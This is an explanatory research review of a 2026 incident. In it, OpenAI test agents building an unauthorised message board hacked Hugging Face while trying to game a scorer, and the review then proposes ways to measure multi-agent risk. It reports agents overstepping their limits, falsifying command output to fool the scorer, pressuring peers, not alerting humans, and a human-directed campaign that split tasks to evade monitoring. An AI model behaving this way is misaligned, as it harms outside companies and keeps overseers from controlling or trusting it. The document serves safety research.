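Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written after OpenAI let the three examine its records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research organisations.

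### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's designers estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the flaw doesn't make it possible to retrieve the flag. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved.

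OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they could install software through a shared service that let them see traces of one another's activity. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

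Agents had been misusing the service since May, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking whether another agent had it. Others found such notes the next day and began writing their own. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using this improvised message board. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the service. An automatic alert on 27 June led security staff to the test and the board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

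Heavy traffic from the agents took the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it two days later, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand how significant it was that agents were communicating with one another.

### From a request for help to an attack

A new board appeared on 8 July. At about 23:00 UTC, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

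Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without exploiting the program, and another agent later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have stopped there, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flag. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym, and it led them to believe the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They spent the following days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. They couldn't easily discover their mistake, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer.

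The agents looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier test runs. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose private data. A second agent reproduced this and posted the result, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

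OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to having administrator access to several of the company's computer clusters.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that used the board (58%) joined the attack, but the 1,200 include agents that had stopped running before it began. Wijk and colleagues also looked at 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, and found that over 90% of them joined, though some took part only briefly.

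The attack began to fade at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but don't know which. The agents had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer, so it is unclear how much the loss of the coordinators contributed to the decline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

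### How the agents organised themselves

On 9 July, an agent joined the board with the same task as the agent that had started the board, but with a much larger reasoning budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then began assigning work to others, and many of them passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the new agent. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

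The coordinator sent roughly 20% of all assignments on 9 July but about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. Protecting the hubs works well in epidemic models, but it requires knowing which agents are the hubs, and in this attack they changed within two days.

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent or ruin its chance of completing its own task. The coordinator assigned several long-running agents to recruit volunteers from agents with little budget left, and these recruiters sometimes applied pressure. When one agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay, another said that the first agent had already spoiled its own chance of a passing score, but that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent noted a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but apparently went ahead.

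A lone agent can't learn much from experiments that might disable it, because it may not survive to use the results, but in a group the survivors can read what happened. Some volunteers did disable themselves. In one five-minute period on 9 July, seven agents stopped running, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. Right afterwards, another agent warned the board against an experiment that several of the seven seemed to have been trying, although Wijk and colleagues didn't confirm that the experiment had stopped them.

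The agents' generosity had limits. Many volunteers believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its answer because the danger to its score seemed too great.

Agents also invented rules for sharing work, such as how to claim a job, ask others to wait or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent took over an absent colleague's job only after announcing a countdown and hearing no objection. Another gave others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then carried it out when none did.

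Since anyone could post under any name, agents could also be wrong about who had sent a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, less than 1% of the messages that weren't pieces of files. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

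The rules occasionally restrained the group. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent obeyed.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, however long it ran. They say this is hard to judge without further experiments, and that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer. Anderson argues that working together helps more in real attacks than in Anthropic's search for software flaws, where a swarm did about as well per token as separate agents. A real attacker can try many things before the defenders respond, and can combine discoveries from different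 places. The Hugging Face attack fits this argument, since agents reused one another's credentials and methods at every stage.

### What later agents inherited

These were test runs, so no agent's weights changed during the attack. Each agent began its task without the others' experience, but the group accumulated memory and skills. An agent that found the board on 11 July could read more than two days of findings and download working tools from a collection of over 5,000 files.

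Ideas spread better when other agents could easily reuse them. At least three agents discovered one technique before the agent that made it popular, but they apparently hadn't posted ready-to-use code, which may explain why no other agents adopted their versions. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes on the board. The first mailbox never received a message. Some hours after the second appeared, another agent copied the idea, and that agent's mailbox collected 124 entries.

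The agents corrected some mistakes on the board but not others. When an agent predicted the time of the next system reset from very little data, the others soon saw that the prediction was wrong. But the belief that the scorer would read their records lasted throughout, presumably because no running agent could observe the scorer at work. A shared store can therefore mislead all its readers about something they can't test, even if it is fairly reliable otherwise.

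On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier intrusion had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

The agents' weights didn't change during the attack, but the main research model had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that shouldn't have it, rose sharply. In some cases, training had reinforced this behaviour. Erasing the board on 6 July deleted what the agents had written but didn't remove their tendency to look for a board, and they built another within two days.

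OpenAI suspects that the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents earned rewards for cooperating through an official tool. That is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it afterwards from records and didn't compare the model with one without that training. The training took place before any release, so it wasn't online learning in the usual sense. A model that kept training on its agents' daily work could pick up the habit the same way, and its operator would have less time to notice.

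### Whether the group made its members worse

Anderson takes seriously both the possibility that some agents rarely refuse to join an attack because their peers influenced them and the possibility that they would have attacked anyway. Some agents cited their peers' example, but he notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

There is good evidence that the board mainly attracted agents working on unsolved tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason, probably because they had longer to exhaust honest approaches.

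The evidence for influence among the agents comes mainly from timing. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. But the rise began when one agent proved that the attack could work, and a working method would have attracted even agents that cared only about their own scores. The agents' own reasoning also supports this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

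| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

Nearly all these agents expected to gain something for their own task, while only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But an agent may not mention peer influence in its reasoning even when that influence affects its behavior, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

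The two reports also describe the main motive differently. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that about 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would deter an agent that wants to steal them, but these agents could already work out the flags.

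Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the intrusion. Across about 1,300 records, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A selection effect could also explain the lack of reports, because agents that are cheating have a reason not to report other cheats.

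The group fairly clearly increased what its members could do, but it is unknown how much it changed what they were willing to do, because nobody gave the same agents the same impossible tasks without a board. Laboratory tests of peer pressure have also had trouble separating ability from willingness so far.

### Whether such groups become more ambitious

Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal will try harder to spread it. When operators shut swarms down, the swarms with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive or re-form.

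The July attack offers limited support. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were faulty, and their goal was only to pass a test. They kept that goal while gaining control of another company's computers, which is evidence against drift, at least over a few days. The board returned after OpenAI erased it, but habits learned in training explain that just as well as selection for persistent goals does. Anderson calls the evidence mixed but expects the effect to grow as agents become more capable.

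The attack also shows that a swarm doesn't need an ambitious final goal to do serious harm. A higher test score was enough.

### What the missing safeguards would have changed

The test conditions differed from those in which OpenAI's customers use agents. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Both models ran without the company's usual filters and standing instructions, and some agents had far more time to reason than its products allow.

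OpenAI later tested how much its usual protections would have helped. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions of one of its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

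Reducing each agent's chance of attacking a hundredfold might not be enough for a very large group. If 3.5% of 20,000 agents would attack without protections, that is 700 agents. With protections that cut each agent's chance to 0.035%, an average of seven would still attack, and if the agents acted independently, the chance that none did would be about 0.1%. Seven agents would probably achieve much less than 700, but a single agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers. Once it posted them, other agents didn't need to repeat the search.

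An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring led staff to the message board in June, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began, but they let the test continue. The company now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule addresses the failure to act in June more directly than any of the filters would have.

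Because the safeguards were disabled, the attack is weaker evidence about the risks of commercial products than about the risks of AI companies' own testing. In that testing, developers deliberately switch off safeguards and run their most capable models before anyone else sees them.

### How independent the investigation was

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed to the seven questions they would answer, one of which it had proposed. It could also remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in the cases they point out.

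According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked investigators to analyse only the period 7–13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the formal starting date, but nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. They did not ask how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. They could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

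These limits affected what Wijk and colleagues could ask more than what they could conclude. They disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motives and describe gaps in the evidence they received. OpenAI first gave them records it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and by their second visit those records still covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. After the investigators said so in their draft, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. The investigators checked it by picking 100 messages at random, and they traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them.

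The fuller records showed that agents had falsified the output of some of their own commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 records. All the cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. The investigators would probably have missed this if they had stopped after two days, as first planned. The falsification also weakens the evidence slightly, because they might have missed more skilful cases.

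Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another described an attacking agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

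The investigators saw no sign that their AI agents had lied, but they couldn't rule it out. A model that behaves like the agents under investigation may miss the same problems they do, like the reviewers in the earlier calculation. Using a model from another company for part of the work would have been a useful check.

The number of messages comes from stored files and simple searches, so it is probably about right. The figures on motives deserve much less confidence because they come from one model's interpretation of another model's reasoning.

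Wijk and colleagues also admit that they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, though they stand by its substance. OpenAI could have refused them access. Their judgements were independent, but investigators with a right of access could also have chosen the questions.

### Coordination between separate test runs

Like OpenAI's agents, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 have worked together without permission. Anderson describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced on 4 August 2026. During cybersecurity tests, the Mythos 5 agents attempted a real supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. They pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept the code.

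Agents in different test runs also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Anderson considers this less serious than the Hugging Face attack and adds that these agents, too, may have been misbehaving before they found one another.

The case also matters for testing. Testers usually treat runs as independent, so they take 10 successes in 100 runs to suggest a 10% success rate. If an early run leaves an account or a working method where later runs can find it, the runs are no longer independent, and a high success rate could mean that one agent solved the problem and the rest copied it. Resetting the test environment between runs won't prevent this if the agents left their notes on a public website.

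Models from two companies behaved this way, so something peculiar to OpenAI's training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But both companies may train their agents in similar ways. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably also trains agents to work under a lead agent, and says confirming this would help show how easily the behaviour arises.

### Agents that work for a human attacker

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude in an espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Neither the agents' refusals nor Anthropic's monitoring stopped the campaign at first, because each task looked acceptable on its own. The attack deliberately exploited non-composition, and it works even with static agents because it requires no learning, infection or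 peer pressure.

The three cases differ mainly in who wanted the agents to cooperate.

| Case | Who arranged the cooperation | What connected the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | The agents | An improvised message board |
| AISI's tests | The agents | Public code repositories and shared accounts |
| GTG-1002 | A hacking group | A system that handed out subtasks |

A defence that works against one kind of cooperation may fail against the other. OpenAI's agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task, so a monitor that read one agent's reasoning had a good chance of noticing. An agent working for GTG-1002 saw only its own piece of the job, so it might have had nothing suspicious to write. Detecting that campaign required connecting the work of several agents. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately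 fails against this kind of attack.

When people direct a campaign, a company can close their accounts and the police can look for them. When agents organise themselves, there may be no hostile customer to ban, and the operator who could stop them may not know that they are cooperating. OpenAI took a week after the last break-in at Hugging Face to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to deliberately build groups of agents like the one in July, and calls this a credible near-term threat. Such attackers could choose more damaging goals than a test score. But they would have to buy or steal computing power, whereas OpenAI paid for tens of thousands of runs by its agents and gave some of them several days.

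## What research would measure these risks

The attack on Hugging Face showed that a large group of agents can break into a company, but researchers can't tell from one incident how often this will happen or which safeguard would do most to prevent it. To find out, they need quantities they can estimate in the same way for different agents and groups. Six quantities would cover most of what they need to measure.

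| Quantity | Definition | An early figure |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of a planted change | Share of planted changes that still affect an agent after a given number of tasks or days | A false lesson still affected 72% of tool requests after 50 tasks |
| Attacker's share | Smallest share of an agent's input that causes a chosen amount of harm | 1% of ratings more than doubled false answers on one subject |
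| Reproduction number | Further agents compromised by one compromised agent, for each topology | Infected agents infected 17% or 55% of those they met |
| Correlation of failures | How much more often agents fail together than they would by chance | 18 of 30 copies chose the same branch name |
| Gain from working as a swarm | Results per token, compared with agents that can't communicate | About 5 software flaws per million tokens instead of 3.2 |
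| Time to detect and undo a change | Time until someone notices it, and until nothing derived from it is active | OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' break-in |

To measure how long a change to an agent survives, researchers can plant the same change in many agents, let them keep working and test them at intervals. An agent can learn from being tested, so it is better to test a copy and then discard it. Some changes will outlast the study, so researchers cannot calculate an average lifetime, but they can still report the share of changes that survive at each test.

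Experiments on the attacker's share of ratings need to vary the number of hostile ratings and the number of honest ones separately. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share, so a good test would mix the same 100 hostile ratings with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 honest ones. If the harm barely changes, a large user base offers little protection.

Researchers can measure detection by planting harmless changes on known dates and recording when the operator's monitors flag them. They should also count false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything would detect every attack immediately. Proving that a change has been undone is harder, because the repair has to hold everywhere the change might resurface. Testers should therefore check the summaries and skills that the agent made from a false note, let the agent resume learning, and check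 again.

### Measuring spread

The reproduction number has three factors: contacts, the chance of adoption and the time an agent stays compromised. Measuring them separately shows an operator which one to reduce.

Researchers can use a harmless tracer, rather than an attack, to track where text travels between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted another agent as infected once its output contained the word. The experiment ran for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. However, agents have no particular reason to refuse a codeword, so the test provides little evidence about adoption.

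*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured adoption in isolation. The researchers gave agents unfinished work in which a prohibited action was already under way and told them to continue. Across four models and 20 scenarios, agents carried out the prohibited action 40–95% of the time, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Direct requests for the same harm succeeded 5 to 45 percentage points less often. The researchers don't claim to have observed an outbreak or measured how often agents misbehave unprompted. With 20 scenarios, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

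Researchers often guess how long agents stay compromised. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects a reproduction number of 21 to 32 for agents with five connections each, assuming that operators clean up 5% of infected agents in each cycle. If operators cleaned up half of them, the same formula would give about 1.6 to 2.4. The attack is the same in both cases, so most of the higher figure comes from an assumed cleanup rate that nobody measured.

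A group may also contain several kinds of agent, and testing each kind separately can miss the risk of an outbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Each compromised networked agent compromises, on average, 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones, while each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. Someone who tested each kind separately would find reproduction numbers of 0.75 and 0.45 and expect outbreaks to die out. But counting new cases of both kinds, a networked agent causes 1.15 and an isolated one causes 1.00. The combined reproduction number is between these, at 1.09, so outbreaks tend to grow.

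Researchers can easily miss contacts between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), assistants had private memories and never messaged one another, but an attack spread between them through documents that their users exchanged. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight hops. The main version of the attack needed assistants to send documents to an outside service, so an operator could stop that version by blocking such connections. The paper also distinguishes assistants that read the original poisoned document from those that caught the attack from another assistant's work. Without this distinction, a document could look contagious just because many agents had read it.

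### Measuring how alike agents are

To measure correlated failure, researchers can give the same inputs to agents that work separately and record which of them fail on each one. They need to do this for copies of one model, for models from one family and for models from different families. Statisticians turn the result into an *effective sample size*, the number of independent agents that would provide the same amount of information:

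n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, n equals N. If ρ is above 0, n cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents there are.

Existing studies measure ordinary errors, not attacks, but their results are discouraging. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models together were worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

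In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) are more hopeful about mixing model families. It was the only measure they tried that raised the limit on independent information, whereas 30 copies debating hard multiple-choice questions produced no more variety than a single agent. The sources agree that variety helps less than the number of models suggests. It is still unclear how much it helps against an attacker, who can search for a weakness that the families share.

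Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted the results for 30 agents from pilots with five or fewer, with an average error of at most 12%. If this also worked for attacks, research would be much cheaper, but it may not, because a group of five has too few contacts to show how an outbreak would unfold among hundreds.

### Separating cooperation from extra effort

A swarm may find more than a single agent does simply because it has done more work. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies to separate the effects of coordination, extra samples and extra thinking. New experiments can separate these effects from the start by including the right controls.

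Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate, in which agents read their peers' answers, with two placebos, in which agents reread their own earlier answers or read answers to unrelated questions. Rereading alone raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and debate came within three points of the same result, so most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from answering a second time.

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) used a similar control. Groups of eight copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and then answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers drifted about 0.18 points per trait more than those of copies that had the same instructions but no discussion. But copies that spent the same number of model calls thinking alone showed about three-quarters of this extra drift without any discussion.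 For a swarm that searches for software flaws, the equivalent control is a set of agents with the same token budget, tools and freedom to choose where to look, but no way to communicate.

### Why a thousand agents can be a small sample

The formula for effective sample size also applies to experiments on groups of agents, where ρ measures how much more alike two agents in the same run are than two agents in different runs. Agents in one run share a history, so a single early warning or mistake may affect all of them.

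If ρ is 0.1, a run with 1,000 agents gives as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1), or about 9.9, independent agents. The table shows how much information a researcher would get by dividing 1,000 agents in different ways.

| Separate runs | Agents in each | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Estimating an average takes much less compute with small groups, but they can't show how a group of 1,000 behaves. Measuring that reliably requires repeating the whole run with fresh agents. A paper that reports a result "across 1,000 agents" from one run contains only one observation of how a group that size behaves.

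Zheng and colleagues estimated correlations between −0.08 and 0.13 for their questionnaire, so a value of 0.1 is plausible but not established for security failures. They recommend treating each group as one observation, which sets a minimum number of runs. With three runs in each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to divide the six results, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs in each condition, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

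### An experiment that varies learning and group size together

Most experiments so far have studied either agents that learn or agents in groups. The missing experiment would vary both, testing groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with learning switched on and off. All eight conditions would use the same model, tasks, attacker and token budget per agent.

Agents with learning on keep their memory and skills from one session to the next. Agents with learning off start each session with an equally long memory on an irrelevant subject, so that prompt length can't explain any difference in results. Each agent can message at most eight others, regardless of group size. At the start, the attacker plants one harmful message with one agent in each group and does nothing more. Over the next 50 tasks, researchers count the harmful actions that follow from each planted message.

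The epidemic example from the mathematical results suggests what this research might find. In that example, each compromised agent contacted eight others per session, and each of those had a 10% chance of adopting the message. Suppose a compromised agent takes one harmful action per session, and stays compromised for one session if it doesn't learn online and five if it does.

| Harmful actions per planted message | Learning off | Learning on |
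|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 agents | 5 | About 4,900 |

In the last cell, the reproduction number is 4, so an outbreak that takes hold compromises about 980 of the 1,000 agents for five sessions each. A study of lone agents would find that learning makes an attack five times as harmful, and a study of static groups would find the same for group size. Multiplying the two results would give a factor of 25 for a large group that learns, which is too low by a factor of about 200.

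The *interaction term* measures that gap. On a logarithmic scale, with Y for the number of harmful actions, it is:

ln Y(group, learning) − ln Y(group, static) − ln Y(alone, learning) + ln Y(alone, static)

With the numbers in the table, this is 8.5 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 0 = 5.3. A value of zero would mean that the two effects merely multiply, so separate studies would be enough to predict the combined risk. A negative value would mean that learning protects groups, perhaps because agents remember a failed attack and warn one another. Studies of lone learners or static groups can't show which is true, because the first term can be measured only in a group that learns.

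The groups of 10 and 100 agents would show how harm grows with group size. A sudden jump between two sizes would suggest a threshold that operators could stay below, while steady growth would leave no obvious safe size.

One planted message is a tenth of the entry points in a group of 10 but a thousandth in a group of 1,000, so experiments should include one series of runs that keeps the number of planted messages constant and another that keeps their share of entry points constant. A message that works on a lone agent may fail in a group, so the attacker should have the same budget for adapting the message to each condition.

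The cost is manageable. Suppose researchers use 1,000 groups of one, 100 groups of 10, 10 groups of 100 and 10 groups of 1,000, both with and without learning. That is 26,000 agents. If each agent does 50 tasks at 100,000 tokens per task, the experiment needs 130 billion tokens, or $130,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. The investigators of the July attack used about three times that much in free access to OpenAI's models. Ten runs of the largest groups would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the table, but not a subtle one. Researchers should publish the results of each run separately, because averaging nine large outbreaks with one that died out would misrepresent both outcomes.

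### Tests that last for months

Fifty tasks are enough to compare conditions, but too few to show what happens to an agent after a year. Chen et al. and Lin et al. both call for tests that follow learning agents over time. Chen et al. found little published evidence on whether a repaired agent stays repaired after it starts learning again.

A test could follow 100 agents through six months of ordinary work. Researchers would plant a change in half of them and test copies of all 100 every week. After three months, operators would try to remove the change without knowing which agents had it. The test needs the unchanged agents for comparison, because learning agents can get worse without an attacker, as Kongsilp's agents did.

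Models go out of date faster than such a study can finish, and a result from six months ago may describe a model that nobody sells any more. Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing the model halfway through and keeping the memory, as real operators do. This would also show whether a poisoned memory still works on the next model, which short tests can't do.

### When to test a changed agent again

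Testers can't repeat every test after every saved note, so operators need a rule for when to retest. The two simplest rules work poorly. If operators retest only after a large amount has changed, they would miss a single altered account number but retest after 1,000 harmless notes about trains. If they retest only on a fixed schedule, such as every 30 days, harmful changes that arise at random times would have 15 days on average to do damage, even if each test catches all of them.

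A better rule would require tests both on a schedule and after any change that affects how much damage a mistake can do, such as a new tool or permission, a new model, access to another shared store, or a large increase in the number of agents. Adding agents matters even if the existing ones haven't changed, because a group can cross the threshold for an outbreak by gaining contacts. The interval between tests should also reflect how fast a compromise spreads, since 15 days could be far too long in a well-connected group.

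METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to address risks from misaligned agents than the current practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale. Company-wide assessments suit learning agents and swarms well because an assessor can examine the data stores, permissions and monitors that agents share. But months may pass between assessments, so they can't replace automatic tests.

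Another option is to reduce the need for retesting. *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes starting every agent from a verified clean state, destroying its environment after use, and setting fixed limits on how many agents and channels one orchestrator can create. This prevents an agent from accumulating any memory, whether poisoned or useful. The group also lists problems it considers unsolved, such as how an agent can check that another agent's internal state is sound before relying on its work.

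### Test environments that resemble real use

In many group experiments, agents have little to do but talk to one another. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw less spread when their agents had coding work, which suggests that experiments with idle agents overstate the risk. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a more natural setting of 36 simulated workplaces and households, each with 3 to 12 people doing ordinary tasks, such as summarising a report and handing it on. The researchers developed the attack on some simulations and tested it on others, to check that it worked beyond the settings it was developed in.

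Realistic environments also need legitimate requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to tell other agents about a software update, so that researchers can check whether a defence wrongly blocks them.

Test environments can have security problems too. Wu and colleagues examined 14 published set-ups for testing agents and found ways for supposedly separate runs to exchange information. Researchers can use a harmless marker to check their own set-ups for such links.

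Even a good simulation leaves doubt about whether the behaviour happens outside it. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) makes this argument about tests for scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, and supplements those tests with incidents collected from public sources. Public reports can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents were running without trouble.

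### Access to records of incidents

Companies hold the records that would fill this gap. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 had already listed 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

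Investigators should establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix would address the cause. METR says that to do this, they need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

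The investigators of the July attack had only part of this access, which helps explain why they could describe the group in detail but couldn't say what its members would have done alone.

Companies would not have to reveal everything to report the six quantities. A short standard record could give the times of the first harmful change, the first alert and the last cleanup, along with the number of agents exposed, affected and running at the time. Incident reports most often need the number running, because 700 attackers among 1,000 agents require a different explanation from 700 among a million.

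Wider access also creates security risks. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March 2026, and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. The damage was limited, and METR increased its spending on security. But an organisation that collects transcripts of successful attacks from several companies would be a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

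### What existing research agendas ask for

Several groups have tried to set priorities for this research, and their lists differ partly because they had different purposes.

| Agenda | Main concern | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Groups of agents | Directory of open problems |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Groups of agents | Invitation to apply for funding |
| Expert survey of 2025 | AI reliability and security in general | Ratings by 53 experts |
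| Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues | Agents that keep learning | Reviews of published research |
| Scoring of 16 frameworks | Groups of agents | Scores for existing guidance |

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues sort the open problems into environment design, provenance (tracing where information came from), protocols, monitoring, containment and attribution. They warn that agents may be able to coordinate in ways that look innocent even to someone who can read every message. If so, researchers should measure what a group does as well as what its members write.

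The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* calls for research on weaknesses found in groups but not in single agents, on combinations of AI systems that defeat each other's safeguards, and on how well cooperation holds up when a few members are malicious. It doesn't mention agents that keep learning. The surveys by Chen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues start from learning and treat other agents mainly as a way for bad lessons to spread. The crossed experiment may be missing partly because it falls between these two lines of research.

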